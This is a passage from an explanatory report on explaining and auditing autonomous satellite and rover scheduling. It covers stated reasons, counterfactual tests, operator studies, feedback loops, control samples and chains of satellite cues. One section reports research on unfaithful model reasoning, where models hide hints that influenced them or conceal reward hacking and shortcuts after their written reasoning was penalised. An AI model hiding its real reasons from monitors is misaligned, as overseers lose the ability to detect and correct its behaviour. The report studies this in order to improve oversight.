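The new term raises the fire's score from 0.59 to 0.662 and the harbour's from 0.60 to 0.698, so the harbour's lead grows from 0.01 to 0.036. Favouring important sites under clear skies seems sensible, but the term penalises a fire for producing smoke if the clear-sky forecast comes from a detector that mistakes smoke for cloud. An operator who knows about fires could notice this from the formula alone, before the satellite misses anything.

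The formula applies to every site in the same way and gives the same scores each time. The operator can test it without knowing why the model proposed the new term, by running the formula on last year's passes, counting how many fires it would have skipped, then deleting the term and counting again. If the model had only output "harbour", the operator would have had one choice and perhaps a sentence of explanation, and a second request might have produced a different answer.

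The rule still doesn't explain the whole schedule. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' search, a gap of 0.036 would make the harbour about 11% more likely than the fire to be chosen next, if everything else were equal. The choice also depends on chance and the earlier schedules. To find out why the fire is missing from the final plan, an operator would need a method like Khan's, which forces the missing target into the plan and measures the loss.

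A rule can also become too long to read. A rule with 40 features could have up to 780 pairs of features, and an operator would learn little from a list of 780 weights. A team that wants readable rules should probably limit the number of terms, even if that makes the schedule slightly worse.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can affect the choice, because a model's output depends on the text it has already written. An explanation that the operator requests after the choice is post-hoc, even if the same model writes it, because it can't have affected the choice. Even reasoning written before the choice can leave out what determined it.

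*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both models are old now, but the method works on any model.

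Training can make the problem worse. Researchers at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to hide its intent and often kept cheating. They advised developers against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google later applied such pressure accidentally, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, which could easily have looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

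The same thing could happen to a team training a model to choose satellite targets. Suppose the model explains that it chose a harbour because it was easy to reach, and reviewers mark down every explanation that mentions convenience. The model may learn to write about the harbour's importance while still choosing whatever is easy to reach. The team would have done better to penalise the choice of target, not the reasoning.

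Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach an answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), from Google DeepMind, found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing on tasks too hard to solve without writing out the steps. A model that has to calculate whether a satellite can turn from a farm to a harbour in time will probably use the figures it writes down. It can prefer a harbour to a forest without writing anything, so I would trust its stated reasons for that preference less.

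### Changing the reason to see if the choice changes

An operator can test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose the satellite has room for one more picture, and a language model chooses the harbour over the suspected fire "because cloud probably covers the fire". The operator changes the forecast to clear sky over the fire, changes nothing else, and asks again. If cloud was the real reason, the model should now be more likely to choose the fire.

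A language model's answers can vary, so the operator should repeat each version of the request. These invented results come from 20 runs of each:

| Change to the request | Runs in which the model chose the harbour |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Clear sky over the fire | 17 |
| Harbour listed last instead of first | 6 |

Changing the forecast made almost no difference to the model's choice, but changing the order of the list made a large difference. The model was mostly choosing whichever site came first, and its remark about cloud was not the real reason. The operator would have missed this by testing only the stated reason, so it helps to also change a few things the explanation left out, such as the order of the list, the names of the sites or a comment about which site the operator prefers. In the Anthropic experiment, researchers similarly added a hint and checked whether the answer changed.

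A reason can fail this test and still be genuine. The model might have rejected the fire because of cloud and because the satellite photographed it an hour ago, with either fact enough to rule it out. Removing only the cloud from the input would then leave the choice the same. If the choice changes only when the operator removes the cloud and also makes the last picture a week old, both facts probably mattered.

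The altered request also has to be internally consistent. If the operator changes the forecast to clear sky but the attached look-ahead image still shows thick cloud, the model may reasonably rely on the image. The operator would have to replace the image too, ideally with a real one of the same place on a clear day.

Testing a language model's past choice requires the original inputs, as replaying an AEGIS choice does, but the language model's inputs also include the prompt. An operator who retasks a satellite by editing the prompt should therefore save every version of it.

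## What operators gain from explanations

An explanation is useful only if it helps an operator fix a plan, catch a mistake or leave a good choice alone. Even a completely faithful explanation can fail to do this. Two teams at JPL have described how people used explanations in their work, but most of the controlled experiments tested students or members of the public.

### Crosscheck and the Perseverance planners

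Science planners used to build most Mars rover schedules by hand. For Perseverance, a program called Copilot builds them on the ground, using the same method as the scheduler designed to run on the rover. It places activities in order of priority and never moves one afterwards, because that would take the rover's slow processor too long. If an activity doesn't fit, Copilot leaves it out. The planners consider every activity they submit mandatory, so they want to know why one was left out.

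*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that shows planners why the scheduler, Copilot, failed to place an activity. Planners see timelines of the activities that Copilot has placed, has yet to place and has failed to place, along with the rover's energy and power use. They can click on a failed activity to see which constraints ruled it out.

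Crosscheck first finds the point in the priority list at which the activity stopped fitting. It reruns the scheduler with the failed activity and only the top half of the list. If the activity fits, the problem is in the lower half; otherwise it is in the upper half. Crosscheck then splits that half in the same way. Searching 32 steps takes five reruns. Once it finds the point, planners can ignore everything placed after it, because changing those placements would not help. Crosscheck then looks for the minimal conflicts that leave the activity no possible start time. In realistic plans, these conflicts have contained at most three constraints.

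Planners can't change all of these constraints. They can't change the fact that two activities both need the robotic arm, but they can allow one to start later. In another of Agrawal and colleagues' examples, an activity required the drill to be stowed, but nothing earlier in the plan stowed it. The planner could fix this by adding an activity that did.

Energy shortages are harder to diagnose because many activities contribute to them. Crosscheck therefore lists everything that has used energy up to a chosen time, with the largest user first. In one example, warming the rover for driving used about 836 kilojoules and warming the arm used 583, while nothing else used more than 69. Cutting small computing tasks would have saved almost no energy. The list can mislead planners because it includes activities that finished before the battery was last full, and these can't have caused a later shortage.

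Planners tested Crosscheck every week during its development by making plans, running Copilot and using Crosscheck to diagnose the failures. Agrawal and colleagues report that users could usually work out what to change from the notes alone. But people without a scheduling background found some terms unfamiliar, such as "valid intervals", the periods when a constraint allows an activity to run. They also had to know that Copilot places activities in priority order, so new users would need more training.

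This evidence is useful because the testers were the people who would do the job. But Agrawal and colleagues don't give the number of planners or failures, or compare the results with those of planners working without Crosscheck. So the tests show that planners could use the tool, but not how much time it saved or how many mistakes it prevented.

### Gaps in a radar constellation

Another JPL team used explanations to help design satellites. NASA was comparing more than a dozen possible groups of radar satellites for measuring movements of the Earth's surface. For each design, a scheduler called CLASP produced a realistic observation plan, and scientists used the plan to estimate how good the measurements would be. An unexplained gap in a plan could therefore count against a good design.

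In *Where is my coverage?*, Maillard, Wells and colleagues (2023) traced such surprises to three causes: scheduler bugs, input mistakes, and differences between what the scientists wanted and what the software had been told to do. After fixing a bug, the team had to show the scientists that the new results were reliable. When the software had followed the wrong goal, the team discussed the plan with the scientists until they found the misunderstanding.

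The scientists used Google Earth to examine plans containing hundreds of observations. They also saw charts of where each satellite pointed and how much energy it had left. If the energy line touched its minimum, the scheduler probably had no room for another observation. A combined map showed all the areas the scientists had requested, and a spreadsheet listed their priorities.

In one design, three satellites flew in formation and switched between viewing the same spot and viewing neighbouring strips. They lost observing time whenever they turned, which left a regular pattern of gaps in coverage over 12 days. The team could explain the whole pattern by showing a single pass over South America.

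Gaps caused by a shortage of energy were harder to explain. An area could go unobserved because observing a higher-priority area far away had already used the energy, so a map of the gap and its surroundings would not show the cause.

The team also found that satellites were spending too much time turning. They changed CLASP to first assign each satellite only the targets it could see at its preferred angle, and to allow turns toward other targets in a second round. This cut the number of turns about tenfold in a 12-day plan for six satellites.

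In 2023, CLASP counted which constraints had blocked each point on the ground but could not yet export those counts as a map. Maillard and colleagues also wanted to show a series of maps, starting with everything the satellites could observe and adding one constraint at a time. In their example, a limit on the Sun's angle removed coverage at high latitudes, and a limit on the instrument's operating time then made the remaining coverage patchy.

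In *Automated Observation Scheduling with CLASP for Mission Analysis and Operations*, Wells (2026) quotes the study's coordinator, Paul Rosen, who called CLASP's ability to handle complicated designs "essential to our success". Rosen was praising the scheduler, so his comment doesn't show how much the charts and maps helped.

### Testing explanations of conflicting goals

To measure the benefit of an explanation, researchers need to compare people who have it with people who don't. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison using three planning tasks: delivering packages, organising a family's afternoon and running a Mars rover. Each task had more goals than any plan could achieve, and participants had up to 30 minutes to find the most valuable combination.

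The rover had four places to visit and ten jobs, including taking pictures and collecting soil samples. Its power, storage and time were limited, and it could send data only when a relay satellite was in range. This setup produced 102 minimal conflicts between goals, compared with 37 in the delivery task and 25 in the family task.

Half the participants could ask why a plan left out a goal. The software then listed what they would have to give up to include it. In the four-site example, a planner who asked about the harbour would learn that including it meant dropping the farm. The other participants had to find such conflicts by trying different plans.

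The researchers recruited members of the public online and analysed results from 100 people per task, 50 with explanations and 50 without. Each person received £5 and a bonus of up to £2.50 for a good plan.

| Task | Effect of explanations on the value of the plans |
|---|---|
| Family afternoon | Significantly higher throughout |
| Deliveries | Significantly higher from 15 minutes onwards |
| Mars rover | Slightly higher on average, but not significantly |

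In the rover task, people who received explanations improved their plans faster at first, but those without explanations caught up. The advantage was larger among people who had already used the software for another task, but it was still not statistically significant at the times reported. Participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three tasks, including the one where the explanations had no clear effect on the plans. High ratings from operators are therefore weak evidence that an explanation improves their decisions.

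The results may also overstate the benefit. Eifler and colleagues removed people who asked no questions from the explanation group, but they could not remove the equivalent people from the other group. If those people were less motivated, the explanation group would have scored higher even with useless explanations.

*Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, the same team's paper on an earlier, smaller version of the study, describes NASA employees as the perfect participants for the rover task, but the team could not use them for administrative reasons. Experienced planners might benefit less from explanations because they already know the common conflicts, or more because they understand the answers better.

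*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether a chatbot would help people use such explanations. The 131 participants were given a harder family task with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. About half chose from fixed questions and received template answers. The others could ask anything, and a language model translated between them and the software that calculated the conflicts.

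The chatbot group scored 20.8 out of 27 on average and the template group 20.5, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the chatbot group rated their explanations as significantly more helpful. They asked half as many questions as the template group, partly because the model could turn one question into several queries. They chose 62% of their questions from the model's suggestions. Such suggestions could help new operators who don't know what to ask.

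### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

Eifler's participants used explanations to improve a plan. Operators often have a different job, which is to accept or reject a choice the software has already made. An explanation can make this harder by making a bad choice sound reasonable.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the system's overall advice. Another also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with a written explanation for each. A third group received the separate assessments without explanations, and a fourth received an explanation without the separate assessments.

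| | Overall advice only | Separate assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People with more information made better decisions overall because they followed the advice more often and it was usually right. They did not get better at recognising when it was wrong. Always following the advice would have given them 75% accuracy. If the advice had been right only 40% of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, the extra information would have lowered their accuracy slightly, from 53.4% to 52.2%.

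The separate assessments caused most of the harm. Showing them reduced the rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, while explanations reduced it only from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could easily be chance. The assessments had this effect when they agreed with each other, which people took as a sign that the advice was correct, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. A satellite operator could make the same mistake if a cloud forecast and a look-ahead image both misclassified wildfire smoke as cloud.

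The format of an explanation can also affect whether people accept a wrong suggestion. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when a wrong suggestion with a text explanation differed from their first choice, participants without AI experience switched to it 73.3% of the time. Participants with AI experience switched 36.9% of the time, and bar charts misled them more often than text did.

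Experiments on a task closer to sensor pointing have had better results. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues), 73 students completed 150 simulated missions, choosing which of two uninhabited vehicles should search an area. They used the automated advice more accurately when the system showed more of its reasoning, but letting them choose how much to see brought no further improvement. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found a similar benefit from showing the reasoning, but none from showing the software's confidence level for each recommendation.

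The research summary in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* includes some studies of this kind that found no improvement and one in which people became too willing to agree.

These results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations stop people from accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. The students could compare the vehicles' routes on a map, whereas Mishra's participants learned how the system had reached its advice but received no new evidence about the car. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

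It suggests that designers should have the system give reasons an operator can check. An operator can check "The satellite's storage is full" against a storage reading, but has nothing to look up for "The harbour is less relevant today".

### Matching the explanation to the time available

Even a reason that is easy to check helps only if the operator has time to act on it. The table gives invented examples for three kinds of sensor.

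| Sensor | When an operator can use the reason | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Before the pass | Preview | "If cloud covers the harbour, the camera will turn to the farm." |
| Drone | Within a few seconds | Alert | "Turning north towards smoke. Press to cancel." |
| Rover | The next day | Replay | "The drive ended late, so there was too little energy for the evening picture." |

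A satellite like CogniSAT-6 has 60 to 90 seconds to look ahead, choose a target and turn towards it. Computing an explanation in that time may be possible, since Khan's software can explain all the impossible requests in a batch of 25 to 50 in under 15 seconds. But an operator would also have to read the explanation, judge it and send a new command before the satellite passed the target. A preview is more useful because it shows what the satellite would do under different sky conditions while there is still time to change its instructions.

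Drone pilots can't study a list of constraints while the camera is turning, but a short alert can tell them what the drone is doing and whether they need to act. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* tested a visual alert for people supervising an automated vehicle remotely. Operators without the alert were more likely to step in, including when they didn't need to. The researchers had expected them to miss more situations that required them to step in. For a drone pilot, an alert that the camera has paused on purpose might be as useful as a warning that something has gone wrong.

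Pilots can read the reason for the drone's choice after the flight instead of during it, if the software saves it. Previewing the alerts before take-off would also help pilots recognise them when they appear.

Rover planners have more time, but their information arrives late. JPL (2025) lists events that make Perseverance's onboard scheduler run again, such as an activity failing or ending early. According to earlier JPL slides, building a schedule can take tens of seconds, while activities have to start within a couple of seconds of their planned times. Nobody on Earth can review each change. The changes could be frequent, since activities on the earlier Curiosity rover took on average 28% less time than predicted.

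Agrawal and colleagues planned to use Crosscheck to replay what happened on the rover. Planners would enter the actual length of each activity and see why a later one was left out of the schedule. They could then change that activity's constraints to make it more likely to be scheduled next time. The ground scheduler can also preview the rover's schedule, because it uses the same method as the scheduler on board.

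### Missing tests with mission operators

None of this research measures whether explanations help mission operators catch bad pointing choices. Agrawal's team worked with real planners but had no comparison group, and Eifler's team, which did have one, did not include mission planners in its study. Khan lists studies with mission operators as future work.

Researchers could test whether explanations help satellite planners by giving them recorded plans, some with deliberate faults such as a mistyped priority or an outdated cloud forecast. Half of the planners would see explanations and half would not. The researchers would measure how many faults each group found, how many good plans it made worse, and how long it took. Some faults should be in the data that the explanations rely on, because even a faithful explanation would repeat them.

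## Auditing what was observed and what was missed

Even a good explanation is limited to what the system recorded. An audit also has to find out what the system missed, which auditors can't learn from a log of good pictures.

Suppose the satellite photographs the farm and the harbour, and both pictures are sharp and free of cloud. These were good choices if the suspected fire at site A was a false alarm and bad ones if it was real, but the log contains the same two pictures in either case.

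A longer log has the same problem. Suppose a satellite searching for ships takes 100 pictures, and 90 of them each show a different ship. It found 90% of the ships if there were 100 in the area, but 9% if there were 1,000. The comparison of AEGIS with blind pointing is similarly limited, since it shows how often the rover hit the preferred rock but not what else was within reach.

### Sixty looks and forty looks

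Counts of what a system found can mislead even when every detection is correct. Suppose two regions, north and south, each have an event in 10% of looks. If the system gives the north 60 looks and the south 40, and gets the average result in both, it finds six events in the north and four in the south, even though the event rate is the same.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Looks | 60 | 40 |
| Events found | 6 | 4 |
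| Events per look | 10% | 10% |

The raw counts make the north seem 50% busier, but dividing by the number of looks removes the difference. With so few events, chance alone could easily have produced 8 and 2, so a real audit would need many more looks to show that two regions were equally busy.

Dividing by the number of looks corrects only for unequal attention. If the system picked the most promising spots in each region, the 10% describes only those spots. The sensor may also work better in one region than the other. If it detects every event in the north but only half of those in the south, equal rates mean that the places it observed in the south had twice as many events per look.

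### How a small lead becomes permanent

The error grows if the system uses the raw counts to decide where to look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this problem in software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers discover crimes only where they patrol, just as a satellite photographs fires only where it points.

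The model is an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two regions. Each day the program draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the matching region and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour. A region with more balls gets more visits, and so more chances to gain balls.

Even if the two regions have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all patrols to one region. If it starts with the 6 and 4 events from the satellite example, the north's long-run share averages 60% and often ends up anywhere between 45% and 75%.

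If the two regions' crime rates differ at all, the region with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that with rates of 10% and 11%, the second region's share of patrols tends to 100%, although a share proportional to crime would be about 52%.

The proof describes the very long run. If the two regions started even, the average drift in this model would take billions of recorded crimes to produce a 90–10 split. Early luck can produce a lopsided split much sooner, so it is the more urgent danger for a system that starts with few records.

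The drift is faster when the regions' rates differ more and when old records disappear sooner. In a simulation based on Oakland, California, the two regions with the most past records had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and each old record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The first region should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model converged on sending every patrol there.

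Reports from residents help because they don't depend on where the patrols go. If such reports are accurate and carry half the weight, the paper's formula gives a long-run share of 46.4% to the region with a 10% rate and 53.6% to the region with an 11% rate. The correct shares are 47.6% and 52.4%, so a small error remains. Calls to the fire service could help in the same way with a satellite that looks for fires.

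### Correcting for the number of visits

Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding records in proportion to visits. If patrols go to one region 90% of the time, the program randomly drops 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other region. In the satellite example, it would drop 60% of the north's six events and 40% of the south's four, leaving an average of 2.4 in each region.

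A method from survey statistics, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, achieves the same balance without discarding anything. It divides each count by the probability of a visit:

- North: 6 / 0.6 = 10
- South: 4 / 0.4 = 10

In the urn simulations, the correction brought the patrols close to their proper shares. It also worked on PredPol, a commercial policing program, when the researchers filtered the incoming records and left the program unchanged. PredPol's predictions were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the correct share instead of varying wildly between runs.

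Neither version can correct for a region that gets no looks, because it has no records to reweight. A region with a 1% chance of a look is almost as hard to correct for, because a single event there counts as 100. The analysis also assumes that officers find crimes at the true rate. Ensign's team warns that the correction might fail if they don't, and it might also fail for a sensor that detects fires better over one kind of ground than another.

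The loop can arise only in a system that learns from what it finds, so AEGIS, with its fixed profile, is not at risk. IO+'s *How AI satellites are transforming maritime security* describes a system that might be, a North Sea service run by Ubotica and two partners that adapts its observations to changing risk signals from several sensors. If detections in an area raised its risk score and the system did not correct for how often it had looked there, the area with the most recorded activity could keep that rank whatever ships did elsewhere. Using several sensors should weaken the effect, as residents' reports do in the policing model.

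### Logs that keep the losers

To correct for where the system looked, an auditor first has to know what it could have looked at. The log therefore needs to include every candidate for each decision, with its score, the parts of the score, and any filter or limit that removed it, as well as the inputs and settings needed for a replay. Some laws already require operators to keep logs, but a log that contains only the chosen targets would be of little use for this correction.

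Auditing is harder when a system sends back only its conclusions. According to Ubotica's *Missions*, CogniSAT-6 detects ships on board, estimates their size and heading, and sends down a 200-byte message instead of a 3-gigabyte file. The message can reach the ground in under ten minutes, while the file would take hours. But an auditor who has only the message can't check the scene for ships the detector missed.

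A basic decision log would be small. At 20 bytes per candidate, a log of 500 rejected candidates would take 10 kilobytes, which the satellite could send at its next routine contact, after the urgent message. If it also sent a few complete scenes chosen at random, someone could check the detector.

A log of rejected candidates becomes much more useful when the auditor compares it with outside records. Suppose a fire service recorded 40 fires within the satellite's reach last season:

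| What the satellite did | Fires | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed the fire | 22 | None |
| Listed the site but ranked others higher | 9 | Weights and priorities |
| Listed the site but rejected it as cloudy | 5 | Cloud detector |
| Never listed the site | 4 | Source of the target list |

Records of the rejected candidates show the operators that better weights might have let the satellite observe up to nine of the 18 fires it missed, while a better cloud detector could have helped with five at most. Without those records, the auditor would learn only the total. The fire service will have missed some fires too, especially in remote places, so the satellite probably missed more than 18.

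### Replaying many choices

An operator can replay one decision to explain it, and an auditor can replay a year of decisions with one input changed and count how many choices change. For example, replacing the cloud detector might change 3% of all choices but 40% of those over snow. That would be a good reason to check the original detector's labels over snow, even if nobody had complained about a missing picture.

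Replay works well for a scheduler that chooses from a fixed list, but it is harder for a system that uses each picture to choose the next. If the replayed system chooses to photograph a harbour where the original photographed a farm, its next choice depends on a harbour picture that nobody took.

The auditor can return to the real record after every decision, which tests each choice separately but leaves out its later effects. A simulator can supply the missing pictures, but the result then depends on how realistic they are, and neither method shows what was actually in the harbour that day.

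### Coverage by region and group

Coverage is simpler to measure. The auditor counts how often the system observed each region or, if the sensor records people, each neighbourhood or group. The auditor then needs to adjust the counts for how often the system could have observed each one, because orbits and weather make some places visible more often than others.

Suppose a satellite photographed the north coast 300 times and the south coast 100 times. If it had 600 cloud-free chances in the north and 200 in the south, it used half of them on each coast. If it had 500 in the south, it used only a fifth of them there, and the operators should be able to explain why. The auditor should, if possible, get the cloud data from a source other than the satellite's own detector, because a detector that mistakes pale southern sand for cloud would also cause the audit to leave out chances the satellite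 missed.

Averages can hide long gaps. A coast may have plenty of pictures even though one village on it has gone unobserved for a year, so the auditor should check the longest gap as well as the total number of pictures. Coverage figures are mainly useful for deciding where to investigate, since there may be good reasons for unequal coverage, and even equal coverage may miss the events that matter.

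### Looking at random places

The most direct way to find out what a system misses is to observe some of the places it passed over. A control sample is a set of observations chosen at random for this purpose.

Suppose 2% of unchosen places hold something important. Each random look then has a 98% chance of finding nothing, and the chance that n looks find at least one important thing is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

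For 149 looks, 0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 0.049, so the chance of finding at least one is 95%. Rarer things need more looks:

| Share of unchosen places that hold something important | Looks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the sensor recognises everything it photographs. If it recognises only 90%, the 149 looks become 165.

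If the auditor finds nothing in 149 looks, they can be fairly confident that the share is below 2%, but not that it is zero. If one place in 1,000 held a serious oil spill, the auditor would have only a 14% chance of finding one in 149 looks. If the auditor finds three, the estimated rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 6%.

The sample has to come from everywhere within reach, not just the system's list of candidates, or it will never include a site missing from that list. A person or a different detector should examine the pictures, because the system's own detector might overlook the same things again.

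### What the control sample costs

Every random look uses time, storage and energy that the system could have used for a look it chose itself. If a satellite takes 100 pictures a day and devotes two of them to the control sample, it needs 75 days to collect 149 control pictures. At ten a day, it needs 15 days but loses a tenth of its ordinary pictures.

A random look can displace more planned pictures if the satellite has to turn. In Kangaslahti and colleagues' simulation, a 45-degree swing takes at least three picture slots, so a random look far to one side could displace seven planned pictures: three while the satellite turned, one for the look itself and three while it turned back. Operators could choose control targets only from places near the satellite's path, but the sample would then provide little information about places further away. A better compromise is to give distant places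 a smaller chance of selection, record that chance, and divide each result by it afterwards, as the Horvitz–Thompson method does.

Whether the sample is worth losing two planned pictures a day depends on what the system is missing, which nobody knows beforehand. If the satellite passes over 5,000 unchosen places a day and 2% of them matter, it misses 100 important places daily, and two pictures would be a small sacrifice to discover this. During a major fire, the operators might reasonably suspend the sample, provided they record the suspension, because the audit won't cover that period.

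Other sources can reduce the number of random looks needed. Another satellite may already have photographed the forest, and a farmer may report crop damage. But these sources have their own gaps and tend to cover places that interested somebody, so it would still be worth keeping a small random sample in the places they don't cover.

### Pairs of pictures at Twitter

An auditor can test whether one feature of a target affects the choice by offering the system pairs of targets and seeing which it picks. Twitter's researchers did this in 2021 to audit the program that cropped pictures for users' feeds.

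Twitter's cropping program scored each point in a picture by how likely people were to look at it, then cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point. Users had posted examples in which it seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra joined portraits of people from two groups into one picture and recorded which person the program chose, repeating this with many pairs. An unbiased program would have chosen each group about half the time, but this one chose women more often than men and white people more often than Black people.

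Part of the disparity came from cropping around a single point. A slight lead in score could determine the whole crop, so a small but consistent difference in scores could become a much larger difference in what people saw. The weighted score for the four sites works the same way, since the fire fell only 0.01 short of being selected. Twitter later stopped cropping ordinary photographs instead of trying to make the cropping fair.

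Cropping happens after the camera has recorded the whole scene, so the researchers could always see what the program had left out. A simulator can give a satellite auditor the same advantage. Suppose the auditor creates 200 pairs of harbours, identical except that one has bright concrete quays and the other dark ones, and lists the bright harbour first in half the pairs. If brightness made no difference, the scheduler would usually choose the bright harbour between 86 and 114 times. If it chose the bright harbour only 60 times, brightness almost certainly affected the choice.

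A simulator also allows closer matching than portraits do, because two portraits may differ in lighting and background as well as in the person shown. But the auditor needs the log of scores to find out how often brightness decides the choice on real passes, because the test doesn't show this and real harbours would seldom be so alike.

### When one satellite tasks another

An audit is harder when another satellite's data prompted the picture. Cueing means using one observation to trigger another, and engineers often split it into a "tip", the alert, and a "cue", the resulting request for a picture.

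Weissman, Ivry and Cohen (2025), in *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence*, describe such a system for ships. It predicts where each ship should be from the position signals that ships broadcast. If the ship is further from the prediction than a set threshold, the system issues a tip with a region, a time and a score between 0 and 1:

score = α × (1 − threshold / error) + (1 − α) / (1 + log(1 + lead time))

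The first term rises with the size of the error. The second measures urgency and rises as the lead time, the number of hours the forecast stays reliable, gets shorter. The weight α sets the balance between them. If a ship is 20 kilometres from its predicted position, the threshold is 5 kilometres, the lead time is two hours and α is 0.5, the score is 0.61. The system then creates a cue, in which the picture's value can fall over time. At a decay rate of 0.3 per hour, that value would be 0.18 after four hours.

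As Weissman and colleagues define it, the cue contains the expected location, the value of the picture over time, and requirements such as the type of sensor, but not the position error or the threshold. An operator who received only the cue could not tell a very unusual ship from a slightly unusual but more urgent one, because both could have a score of 0.61. A ship 4.9 kilometres off course would produce no tip.

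The system can also generate tips from its own pictures. It converts each new picture into a list of numbers and compares them with the average for earlier pictures. If the difference is large enough, it issues a tip for another look. It can't generate this kind of tip for a place that no satellite has photographed, because there are no earlier pictures for comparison. Without outside alerts, the system could keep returning to places it already watches.

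Losses also build up along the chain. Suppose the first satellite detects 80% of fires, 90% of its alerts arrive in time, and the second satellite has room for 70% of the requests it receives. Only about 50% of fires get a close-up picture (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504). The second satellite's operators would see that they had met 70% of requests and might think the system was doing fairly well.

### FAME and scheduling in orbit

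The Federated Autonomous MEasurement (FAME) project, which JPL leads with several satellite companies, would make such chains much more common. Open Cosmos, which built two of the satellites, says they will be able to task themselves or one another "without human intervention".

*Multi-Asset New Observing Systems Flight Demonstration* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a user would submit a request to a portal, and software would negotiate with several satellite operators to decide which should fulfil it. No central body coordinates the satellites, because different institutions are responsible for them. If cloud, a fault or a more important request prevents an observation, the software automatically issues a replacement request. It can also link steps. After a report of volcanic activity, for example, it might order images, measure the heat in them and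 estimate how fast lava is flowing.

FAME formally began in summer 2025. In May 2025, Chien's team was preparing three spacecraft, and NASA JPL later planned to have the system on seven by spring 2026 and 20 by late 2027, with a stretch goal of 60 by summer 2028. Byrne's schedule starts slightly later and expands to the full network in the project's second and third years, when FAME is meant to process thousands of automated alerts and carry out hundreds of tasking commands. Both schedules set targets for a demonstration, so they don't show that 50 satellites are already tasking one another.

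Ubotica, which supplies the software for two of the FAME satellites, has also moved scheduling on board, in a maritime demonstration that SatNews reported on 5 November 2026. When a satellite makes its own schedule, operators may never see the alternatives unless the satellite saves them and sends them to the ground.

### Following a chain of cues

Suppose satellite 1 mistakes morning mist at site A for smoke and cues satellite 2, which drops the farm to take a closer look. The farm's owner complains to the company that runs satellite 2. Its log shows an urgent request and a correct response, because the mistake is in the other company's records. To trace it, an auditor would need something like this from both companies:

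| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| Satellite 1 detects smoke | The picture, detector version, score and threshold |
| Satellite 1 sends a cue | The cue's identifier, the detection that caused it, the time and the recipients |
| Satellite 2 accepts the cue | The time, the rival targets and their scores, and any picture it dropped |
| Satellite 2 takes the picture | The picture, the time and the direction in which the camera actually pointed |
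| Software analyses the picture | The result, and any further cue it triggers |

Each record should include the identifier of the one before it, so that the auditor can follow the chain back from the missing farm picture to the mist. The satellites' clocks also need to match closely. If they differ by a minute, a cue may seem to arrive before the detection that caused it.

Operators should also keep records of failed cues. If two satellites refuse a request and a third accepts it, a record of only the final picture would omit the refusals and the delay. This is especially important with FAME, which sends replacement requests automatically, because a user could receive a satisfactory picture without learning that three earlier attempts had failed.

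Companies may be reluctant to share records that reveal what other customers requested. They could routinely share the identifiers, times and outcomes, and release the rest to an independent auditor when someone disputes a choice. The companies would need to agree to this before their satellites start tasking one another, because nobody can recover deleted records.

### What is public about Sentient

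The US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, has developed a system called Sentient that seems to do similar work with classified data. Redacted documents and a 2019 report in The Verge describe it as combining information from many sources, learning normal patterns, looking for anomalies and helping direct satellites towards them. The public material doesn't include error rates or make clear how often Sentient can redirect a satellite without a person's approval. Outsiders therefore can't audit its choices, though officials with access to its records might be able to.

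### Depending on views the system chose

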